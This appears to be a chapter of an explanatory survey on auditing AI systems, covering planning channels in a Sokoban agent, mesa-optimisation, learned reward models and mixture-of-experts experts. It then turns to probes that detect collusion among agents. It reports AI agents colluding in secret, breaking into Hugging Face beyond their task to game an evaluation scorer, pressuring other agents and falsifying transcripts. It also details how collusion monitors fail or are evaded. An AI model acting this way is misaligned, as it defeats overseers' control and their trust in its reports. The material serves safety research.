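The walking results for random directions varied greatly, so some of these directions were also fairly effective. The difference in the averages is still large, and the agent's map changed along with its behaviour. The test used 200 levels of each type, but these were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

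In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then found the plans in a similar agent without probes. The network's state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. The researchers inspected them all and classified 59 as path channels. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from there.

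Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, and to 37 random path channels by 41.3 per cent, so the greater number of path channels does not explain their larger effect. Editing the box channels changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for edits based on probes. For channels that represent the agent's own path, editing the channels worked in 53.2 per cent of cases and probe-based edits in 20.7 per cent.

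With the plans visible in single channels, the researchers could also read part of the planning procedure from the weights:

1. The network marks short path segments next to boxes and targets.
2. Weights between the path channels extend each segment by a square or so at a time, and favour going straight over turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
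4. Where two directions compete at one square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The account led to a successful prediction. Taufeeque and colleagues had trained the agent on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. They also found similar mechanisms in four other training runs. Their account is partial because they could not interpret 21 of the channels, but the part they read from the weights applies to every level, not only those they tested.

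### When a trained network is itself an optimiser

These agents may be examples of what *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls mesa-optimisers. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. If it produces a network that is also an optimiser, that network is a mesa-optimiser and its objective is the mesa-objective. The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it. In Leela, the candidate would be the network that the search program calls, not the attention head in layer 12.

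The definition concerns how a system works inside, so behaviour alone doesn't show whether it applies. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so, although the person who designed it did.

The two objectives can differ even when the network does well in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, which earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, only the first objective leads it to the door. If the agent plans well, it may pursue the wrong objective competently. Reading the training code would not reveal the problem, because the code contains only the objective the developers wrote.

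Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their *Sokoban* agent is a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that itself searches for options that score well on an explicit objective. The claim about search is well supported, since the network extends, abandons and chooses between paths. The claim about an explicit objective is more debatable. The values in the path channels work somewhat like a score, as targets raise them and obstacles lower them. But the channels do not represent the 0.1-point penalty that the agent received for each step during training. The agent usually takes the shorter path only because that path connects the box and target first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths. Whether the agent has an explicit objective depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

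The evidence for search in Leela's network is weaker. The chess experiments find representations of future moves and some of the attention heads that carry information about them, but they don't identify a score that the network uses to compare whole lines of play. The look-ahead could be part of a search, or one of many influences on a quick judgement.

### Learned reward functions

The objective can also be a learned part. In the game *CoinRun*, a character runs through a level to reach a coin. Reaching it gives a reward of 10, and every other step gives 0. In the doctoral thesis *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained networks to predict this reward from the images before and after each step. The networks had low error on test data, so someone reading a diagram of the system could reasonably label this part "reward for reaching the coin".

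The label was wrong in new situations. The networks predicted no reward for some edited images where the character did reach the coin, and a high reward for images of random pixels. Filan started from a real step and adjusted its pixels 128 times to raise the predicted reward, which reached 1,401, although the true maximum is 10. Some edits did not harm the prediction, which was still 9.8 in one example where both the character and the coin were moved to the left. But probes could not find an accurate linear representation of the distance between the character and the coin, which one would expect in a network that computed the reward sensibly.

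The networks had low test error despite this because the test data resembled the training data. An agent trained against such a network could learn to seek whatever the network scores highly, much as the chat model in the auditing game had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models. The thesis could not establish what the networks computed instead, so an auditor in that position would know that the label is wrong but not what should replace it.

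Filan also tried to divide networks into parts using their trained weights instead of their design. The method groups neurons into clusters with strong connections inside each cluster and weak connections between them. In several image classifiers, an unusually large number of clusters were more important to accuracy than random groups of neurons of the same size. Many clusters also responded to related features of the input, but they did not specialise in particular classes of image, such as dogs.

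### Experts as units of analysis

In a mixture-of-experts model, the designers build in separate experts but leave training to decide what each one is for. A learned router gives each expert a score for the current token, and only the highest-scoring few run. If x is the token's vector, Eᵢ is expert i and rᵢ is its score, the output is

y = Σ rᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts.

Experts are convenient units to analyze because they are easy to list and most are inactive on any one token. They help explain a model only if each does something coherent. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that experts in toy models mixed fewer features in each neuron than ordinary networks did, with similar error. The toy models used artificial data, so it was unclear whether the result would hold for large transformers.

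*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compares experts in a range of mixture-of-experts language models with ordinary MLPs and reports that the experts are easier to interpret. The advantage grew as the router chose a smaller share of the experts for each token. The paper therefore recommends the whole expert rather than the neuron as the main unit of analysis.

*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) used a sparse dictionary of about a million features to study whether experts specialise. In every layer it examined, more than half of the features had a single dominant expert, and almost none had four. This supports the idea that experts specialise, but it doesn't mean each expert has only one function. If a layer had 128 experts and half a million features were divided evenly among them, each expert would dominate about 4,000. A short label for an expert would then have to be very general, and an auditor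 looking for one dangerous capability would still need to look inside the expert.

The router needs its own explanation because it determines when each expert runs, which a description of what the expert does leaves out. The router can also hide an expert's importance, as redundancy did in the toy network, by replacing a blocked expert with another that does nearly the same thing.

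## Monitoring and investigating groups of agents

Developers build some systems from several agents, which are language models that work through tasks in steps and exchange messages. An audit of such a system may need to examine the group as a whole, because a group can have a property that none of its members shows.

Suppose two trading agents each decide every day whether to buy a share, and each buys about half the time with no visible pattern. If they make the same choice on 20 days in a row, the pair looks suspicious, because two independent series of coin tosses would match for 20 days only about once in a million times. An auditor who reads the records one at a time would miss this, because each record looks random on its own.

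Agents collude secretly when they coordinate towards an outcome their operator has not approved and keep the plan out of the messages the operator reads. For example, two of four agents acting as stock analysts might coordinate to steer an investment committee towards a certain company. One praises the company, and the other raises doubts about its rivals. Each argument is defensible on its own, but together they bias the committee's decision.

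In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) included this scenario in NARCBench, a benchmark for methods that detect collusion. They define collusion as two or more agents communicating, directly or through others, and then each taking an action that the operator regards as harmful. They would prefer to require that the communication caused the actions, but testing this would mean rerunning the conversation without certain messages, which is not always possible.

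### Combining one score per agent

Their framework, HELIOS, uses a probe as a sensor on each agent.

1. The monitor records each agent's activations at the last token of its public messages, in five middle layers.
2. A linear probe, trained on conversations where the researchers know who colluded, supplies a direction d that separates colluders from honest agents.
3. Each agent j gets the score s_j = z_j · d, where z_j is its activation vector.
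4. A rule combines the scores into one number for the group, and the monitor raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold.

The last step is a problem in statistics. If the monitor knew which group G might be colluding, it could use the likelihood ratio

Λ_G = p_G(X) / p₀(X),

where p_G(X) is the probability (or density) of the observed data X if G colludes, and p₀(X) is the same quantity if nobody does. When both are known exactly, no other test catches more collusion at the same rate of false alarms.

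In practice the monitor doesn't know G. Among n agents there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more, which makes 11 groups for four agents and over a million for 20. The monitor can take the largest ratio over all groups, or a weighted average of the ratios:

Λ_max = max Λ_G

Λ_avg = Σ π(G) Λ_G,

where the weights π(G) add up to 1. The first version also has to try different values for anything else that is unknown, such as how far collusion raises an agent's score. Neither version is guaranteed to be the best test. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is at least as good as every other against all possible groups, and they suspect that none exists.

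Suppose, for example, that a group has five agents and that honest agents' scores vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. To keep false alarms at 1 per cent, the alarm threshold should be 2.88 for a rule based on the highest score and 1.04 for a rule based on the average.

| Scores of the five agents | Highest | Average | Which of the two rules raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
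| 3.4, 0.2, 0.1, −0.3, −0.4 | 3.4 | 0.6 | Highest score |
| 1.6, 1.5, 1.4, 1.3, 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Average |
| 2.7, 2.6, −0.4, −0.5, −0.6 | 2.7 | 0.76 | Neither |

In the first group, one agent does most of the plotting. In the second, all five are slightly unusual. In the third, two agents stand out, but neither is extreme enough to trigger the first rule. A third rule could subtract the average of the lowest three scores from the average of the highest two. It gives 3.15 for the third group, which is above the threshold of 2.82 that would keep its false alarms at or below 1 per cent. But it gives only 2.0 and 0.25 for the first two groups, so each rule detects exactly one group.

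Rose and colleagues make a similar argument about time. If an agent colludes rarely but shows strong signs of it, the monitor should use the highest score so far. If the agent colludes constantly but shows only weak signs, adding up the scores works better.

They tested five rules.

| Rule | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score |
| Deception Split | The average of the two highest scores minus the average of the other two |
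| Asymmetry Probe | A trained combination of the scores' variance, range, average and split |
| Sorted Concatenation | A classifier trained on the activations of all the agents, arranged by score |
| Activation Alignment | The average cosine similarity between pairs of agents' activations |

The first two are special cases of Λ_max. If the scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and exactly two of four agents collude, then

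log Λ_max = S² / (2σ²),

where S is the Deception Split. Real scores are unlikely to be independent, since the agents read each other's messages. The general test over groups of any size is part of the framework, but Rose and colleagues did not evaluate it.

### Three settings and four models

NARCBench has three settings, and researchers train their probes only on the first.

- **Core** consists of 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields. Four agents discuss two options and vote. In one scenario they allocate a liver, and two of them have secret instructions to favour a patient whom the hospital's largest donor wants to help. Each scenario also has a control run in which all four agents are honest.
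- **Transfer** consists of 72 runs with different kinds of interaction, such as code review, stock analysis and news writing. Half are control runs.
- **Stego** is a card game. One agent counts cards and passes the count to a partner through innocent-looking table talk, using signals that the two agreed in private. There are 20 collusion runs and 20 control runs.

The table gives the range of AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) over the five rules for each of the four open models. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen collusion run scores higher than a randomly chosen control run, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

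| Model | Core | Transfer | Best rule on Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | Deception Split | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | Asymmetry Probe | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | Asymmetry Probe | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | Activation Alignment | 0.40–0.99 |

The Stego results are the most impressive, because the collusion is hard to see in the text. Even when given examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 collusion runs from the transcripts. But the best rule in each cell is known only in hindsight, and an operator has to choose one in advance. An operator who picked Deception Split because it did best on Qwen's Transfer runs would get 0.40 for GPT-OSS on the card game, which is worse than chance. GPT-OSS has results for only three of the six Transfer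 families, because in the other three every attempt at collusion ended in a refusal or failed the researchers' checks.

A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. With Llama on Transfer, the best rule detected only 38 per cent of collusion runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The setting has only 36 honest runs, so a 1 per cent rate allows no false alarms. Collusion is also harder to detect in larger groups. With Qwen, two colluders among eight agents lowered the best AUROC on Transfer to 0.64, and the other four rules fell to between 0.45 and 0.58, although collusion in the card game remained easy to detect.

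Rose and colleagues suggest that a monitor could accumulate evidence over many rounds, although they leave the testing to later work. The monitor starts with a total W of 1 and multiplies it each round by a factor E:

W_t = W_{t−1} × E_t.

E must average at most 1 when nobody colludes, whatever happened in earlier rounds. If the alarm goes off when W reaches 1/α, the chance of a false alarm over the whole conversation is at most α. To keep the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, W has to reach 100 before the alarm goes off, which takes three rounds if each round multiplies W by 5.

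### Collusion that nobody instructed

All the colluding agents in NARCBench are instructed to collude. To test the probes on collusion that arises without instructions, Rose and colleagues used an environment by Shi and colleagues in which two agents review each other's work. A bug prevents the agents from sending each other enough text to check the work properly, but they sometimes approve it anyway.

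At least one agent approved unverified work in 229 of 480 rounds. The best rule, Sorted Concatenation, reached an AUROC of 0.73, and Activation Alignment reached 0.64. The other three, all built from individual scores, did no better than chance. The probes transferred only partially, and it is unclear what they should have detected, because an agent that approves unverified work may be colluding or may just have poor judgement. Rose and colleagues could not tell which. They also counted rounds in which only one agent did this, although their definition of collusion requires two.

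### Instruction or decision?

Rose and colleagues tried to keep the probes from learning superficial cues. They varied the names and wording, gave all four agents the same final request, and confirmed that a probe could not separate two random halves of the honest agents. But the instruction to collude was still in the colluders' context when the probe read their activations. Every colluder in the data had been instructed to collude and had done so, and no honest agent had been given that instruction. Cases in which instructed agents did not collude could have shown whether the probe detected the instruction or the collusion itself, but the researchers discarded 14 of the 50 collusion runs on Core because the agents had not clearly colluded.

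Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, argue that collusion probes mostly detect whether an agent was told to collude, not whether it decided to. They reused the 50 committee scenarios with Qwen3-14B and groups of three to eight agents. Their main addition is a set of refusers, agents that receive the same instruction and private-channel invitation as the colluders, plus a note saying that they have decided not to take part. The refusers then refuse in private.

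A probe can learn any difference between the two groups in its training data. Mohsin and Rahman therefore list what differs in each comparison besides the agents' own words.

| Comparison | What differs | What a high AUROC may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and honest agents | Instruction, goal, decision | Any of the three |
| Colluders and refusers | Refusal note, goal, decision | Any of the three |
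| The same, with the instruction and private messages deleted | Nothing else | Only what the agents wrote |
| Agents with the same prompt who chose to join or refuse | Decision | The decision |
| Agents with a goal trained into their weights and agents with honest training | Weights, goal, decision | The goal, the decision or another trace of training |
| Any groups, scored after the vote | The outcome | The outcome itself |

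NARCBench uses the first comparison. The researchers infer each agent's decision from its behaviour, so even the fourth comparison is an imperfect test of the decision. They therefore draw conclusions only where several comparisons agree.

A probe trained by the NARCBench recipe on the new data could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A reconstruction of another published detector, AcMAS, flagged 88 per cent of colluders, 85 per cent of refusers and 19 per cent of ordinary honest agents. Both detectors respond to the instruction to collude, which refusers also received. Colluders are also easy to distinguish from ordinary agents without using the model's internals. A simple classifier that used only message length, speaking order, number of messages and group size reached 0.88 on that comparison, but only 0.54 for colluders against refusers.

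Mohsin and Rahman then trained two better probes. They trained the first, a stronger monitoring probe, to separate colluders from honest agents, refusers and several other groups that resemble colluders, such as agents who coordinate in private for an honest purpose. They trained the second, the decision probe, only on agents who had received the collusion instruction with a sentence saying the choice was theirs. Of these agents, 1,802 joined and 560 refused.

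| Test | Stronger probe | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction and private messages deleted | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choice: joiners against refusers | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Goal trained into the weights against honest training | 0.995 | 0.928 |
| Attempts caught before the vote, at 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |

The central result is that the score of Mohsin and Rahman's own best probe fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when they deleted the instruction and the private conversation from the context, kept the agents' public messages the same, and recorded the activations again. The score fell less in other tests, to 0.75 for code review, 0.77 for Qwen3-32B and 0.80 for Mistral-Small-24B. Before running those tests, they had decided that only a score of 0.75 or lower would count as a full replication, so only code review qualified.

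The deletion test is harsh because a model recomputes its activations from the text in its context. Agents agree or refuse in the private messages, so deleting them also removes much of the evidence of a decision. In the same test, the decision probe's accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.73. The remaining accuracy shows that the public messages carry some trace of the decision, but a drop in accuracy alone doesn't prove that the stronger probe was detecting only the instruction.

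Comparing agents that received identical prompts provides clearer evidence. The stronger probe flagged 90 per cent of the runs in which agents acted on the collusion instruction, but also 59 per cent of those in which they received the instruction, made no private deal and did not vote for the target. The probe therefore responds partly to what agents decide, but it often flags agents that have not colluded.

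### Clues from the vote and the public discussion

The vote can also inflate a monitor's score. Mohsin and Rahman call an attempt successful if every colluder votes for the target option, so a rule that reads no activations and flags any run with a vote for the target reaches an AUROC of 0.990 on successful attempts. The same rule detects nothing before the vote. In a test that also included failed attempts, language models judging the transcripts scored 0.67 before the vote and 0.97 after it.

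Mohsin and Rahman say that NARCBench's committee runs have this flaw. This is uncertain because Rose and colleagues describe the Core activations in one place as an average over the three rounds of discussion and in another as coming from the final phase. Either way, the Core results don't show how well the probes detect failed attempts, because Rose and colleagues kept only runs in which both colluders voted for the target.

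Probes may also look better than text-based monitors because the text contains little evidence of collusion. In 57 per cent of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman gave a classifier the option that each agent had supported in each public message. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it caught 5 per cent of attempts, while the stronger probe caught 86 per cent. Much of the probe's advantage therefore comes from access to the instruction, which is not in the public record.

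### A goal without an instruction

If probes could only recognise an instruction, they should fail when there isn't one. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by using a form of LoRA to train the goal into the model's weights. They trained one version on replies from colluding agents that had followed their instructions, with the instructions removed, and another on replies from honest agents that had worked together. They then gave both versions the same honest prompt in ten new scenarios. In a pilot, agents with the first version voted for the target 96 per cent of the time, and agents with the second never did.

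The stronger probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. It still reached 0.991 when the researchers used only public messages written before any colluder had argued for the target. A classifier based on agents' public positions reached 0.76 over all messages. The probe therefore detects something that an instruction can cause but that can also arise without one.

However, the probes may be detecting a trace of the fine-tuning rather than a goal. Narrow fine-tuning can leave traces in a model's activations that reveal the subject of the training even on unrelated text. Comparison with the honestly trained model controls for fine-tuning in general, but training on the colluders' replies may have left its own trace, such as a certain tone. The alarm threshold chosen for instructed agents also did not transfer to these groups. At that threshold, the stronger probe flagged every group with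 the implanted goal, but also 21 per cent of groups with honest training and 28 per cent of groups with the unchanged model. The decision probe had no false alarms but found only 14 per cent of the groups with the goal.

An intervention gives some evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects. Erasing the stronger probe's direction from the colluders' activations lowered their success rate from 41 to 26 per cent, while erasing a random direction did not lower it. But adding the direction to refusers did not make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the direction represents an active goal that the agent has not refused, rather than the decision to act on that goal.

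### What remains of the original claim

The results still support Rose and colleagues' broad claim that activations contain evidence of collusion that transcripts may lack. Probes can find agents with a hidden instruction or goal, including in tasks and wordings absent from the probes' training data. This is useful when the monitor cannot see the instruction or goal, for instance because an attacker slipped it into an agent's input or the agent acquired it during fine-tuning. The near-perfect scores do not show that probes can identify which agents will act on such instructions or goals. The decision probe comes closest, but at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent it misses more than half of attempts, and more training examples did not help.

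The claim that these methods detect a property of the group is weaker. In an early version of Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark, "colluders" with no partners were detected every time, so the signal can come from a single agent. They also evaluated a version of the general test that Rose and colleagues had not tested. It detected 85 per cent of attempts, no better than the 86 per cent detected using the highest score alone.

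Group rules are more useful for naming the colluders. For each possible set of suspects C, Mohsin and Rahman compute

S(C) = (average score in C − average score of the rest) / √(1/|C| + 1/|R|),

where R is the rest of the agents and |C| and |R| are the sizes of the two sets. For any given size, the best set consists of the highest-scoring agents, so 1,200 agents require only 1,199 comparisons instead of one for every possible set. On the committee task, this method named the colluders exactly without knowing how many there were. But those agents were also the ones who had received the instruction. A pair like the two traders, whose agreement shows only when someone compares them, would require a different test. Of the rules in NARCBench, Activation Alignment comes closest, since it compares agents with each other and doesn't use their individual scores.

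It is not yet known whether probes can detect collusion that develops without instructions. On episodes that Shi and colleagues released, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance, while a classifier that counted words reached 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly. But when Rose and colleagues generated their own episodes from Shi and colleagues' set-up, a language model classified only 2 of the 229 collusive rounds as ones in which the agents put the collusion into words. The best kind of monitor may depend on how the agents communicate, even within one research environment.

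Neither benchmark shows how well a monitor would withstand agents trained to evade it. In Mohsin and Rahman's study, just telling all the agents about the monitor reduced the share of attempts caught at a fixed threshold from 87 to 71 per cent, and also telling colluders to avoid detection reduced it to 55 per cent. Both studies require little compute to repeat. Mohsin and Rahman used about 606 GPU-hours on two ordinary 16 GB graphics cards, but applying their method requires access to every agent's activations.

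### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Rose and colleagues mention the incident as a reason to monitor groups, but it is a difficult case for their method because nobody had told the agents to collude and there were far more of them than the eight in the largest NARCBench test.

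The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their main evidence was text, not activations:

- a copy of the main message board that the agents had set up without permission, with about 1.2 million entries, on which they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files;
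- about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and written reasoning of one agent run.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators analyzed the roughly 1,200 that took part on the board. Because these were not a random sample, the analysis can show what this group did but not how likely a typical agent was to join in. OpenAI first provided a smaller set of transcripts, then supplied more after the investigators pointed out gaps. The investigators then checked that the final set contained the vast majority of the relevant activity.

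There was far too much text for three people to read, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the messages into categories and search the transcripts, with about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although some of the credits paid for other analysis. METR calls the AI agents it relied on "often-unreliable". SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes a similar passage from the report, apparently about the same agents, which says their judgement was significantly worse than human researchers'. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models whose agents ExploitGym was testing, so the agents doing the analysis may have shared blind spots with some of the agents they studied.

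### What the group's records revealed

Investigators could learn from a single transcript why an agent joined the attack. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they were inclined to help the other agents and expected it to do so. The wider purpose became clear when investigators combined the records. Many agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a general way to make the automated scorer accept a false solution. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that they had a universal cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

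The combined records also showed a division of labour. While one agent was active, it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agent runs that the investigators chose at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Someone who read only one of these nine runs might just see an agent following another agent's request.

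Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances on their own task but could give the others information. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. The transcript of such a run, read alone, could look like an ordinary crash or a foolish mistake. The messages before and after it show that the agent risked failure to get information for the group.

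The board also showed how quickly the group changed direction. On 11 July, hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack, and about 700 eventually took part. Of the 533 agents that were active at the time and had been on the board for at least four hours, over 90 per cent joined quickly. By that afternoon, the attack accounted for about 60 per cent of the messages and files.

Much of this effort rested on the agents' false belief that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached a solution. They organised several large projects around that obstacle. METR believes that OpenAI had not implemented any such check. Reading more of the agents' reasoning would not have corrected the error, because the agents agreed with each other, so the investigators needed information about the evaluation itself.

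### What stayed uncertain

The investigators don't know how much the cooperation helped. METR lists several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. But the group never reached its main goal during the period under investigation, and some of its coordination may have been a distraction. It is also unclear why many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack that METR had identified, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

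Some of the numbers depend heavily on how the classifier defined a category. One search found that at least 20 per cent of agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50 per cent. The timestamps are reconstructions, and the records omit a small part of the communication, including some on other boards. Names also confused the investigators, who first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project and learned on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

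The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate. Six closely resemble ones METR had described in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI set the dates, and said it chose 13 July as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. Hugging Face gives the same date for cutting off the agents' access, and the transcripts are consistent with this. OpenAI has also said that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. METR did not examine either matter, or how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators could not run new tests on the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

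OpenAI's own report, also from August, drew partly on METR's work. METR did not see it before publication and did not check its claims, so agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the text notes. The investigators say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about the draft, but they stand by their conclusions.

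The most serious doubt is whether the transcripts are accurate. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of them, about 7 per cent. All the cases METR found were small tests. But its automated search missed several known examples, and more careful falsification would have been harder to detect, so METR cannot rule out that other entries are false.
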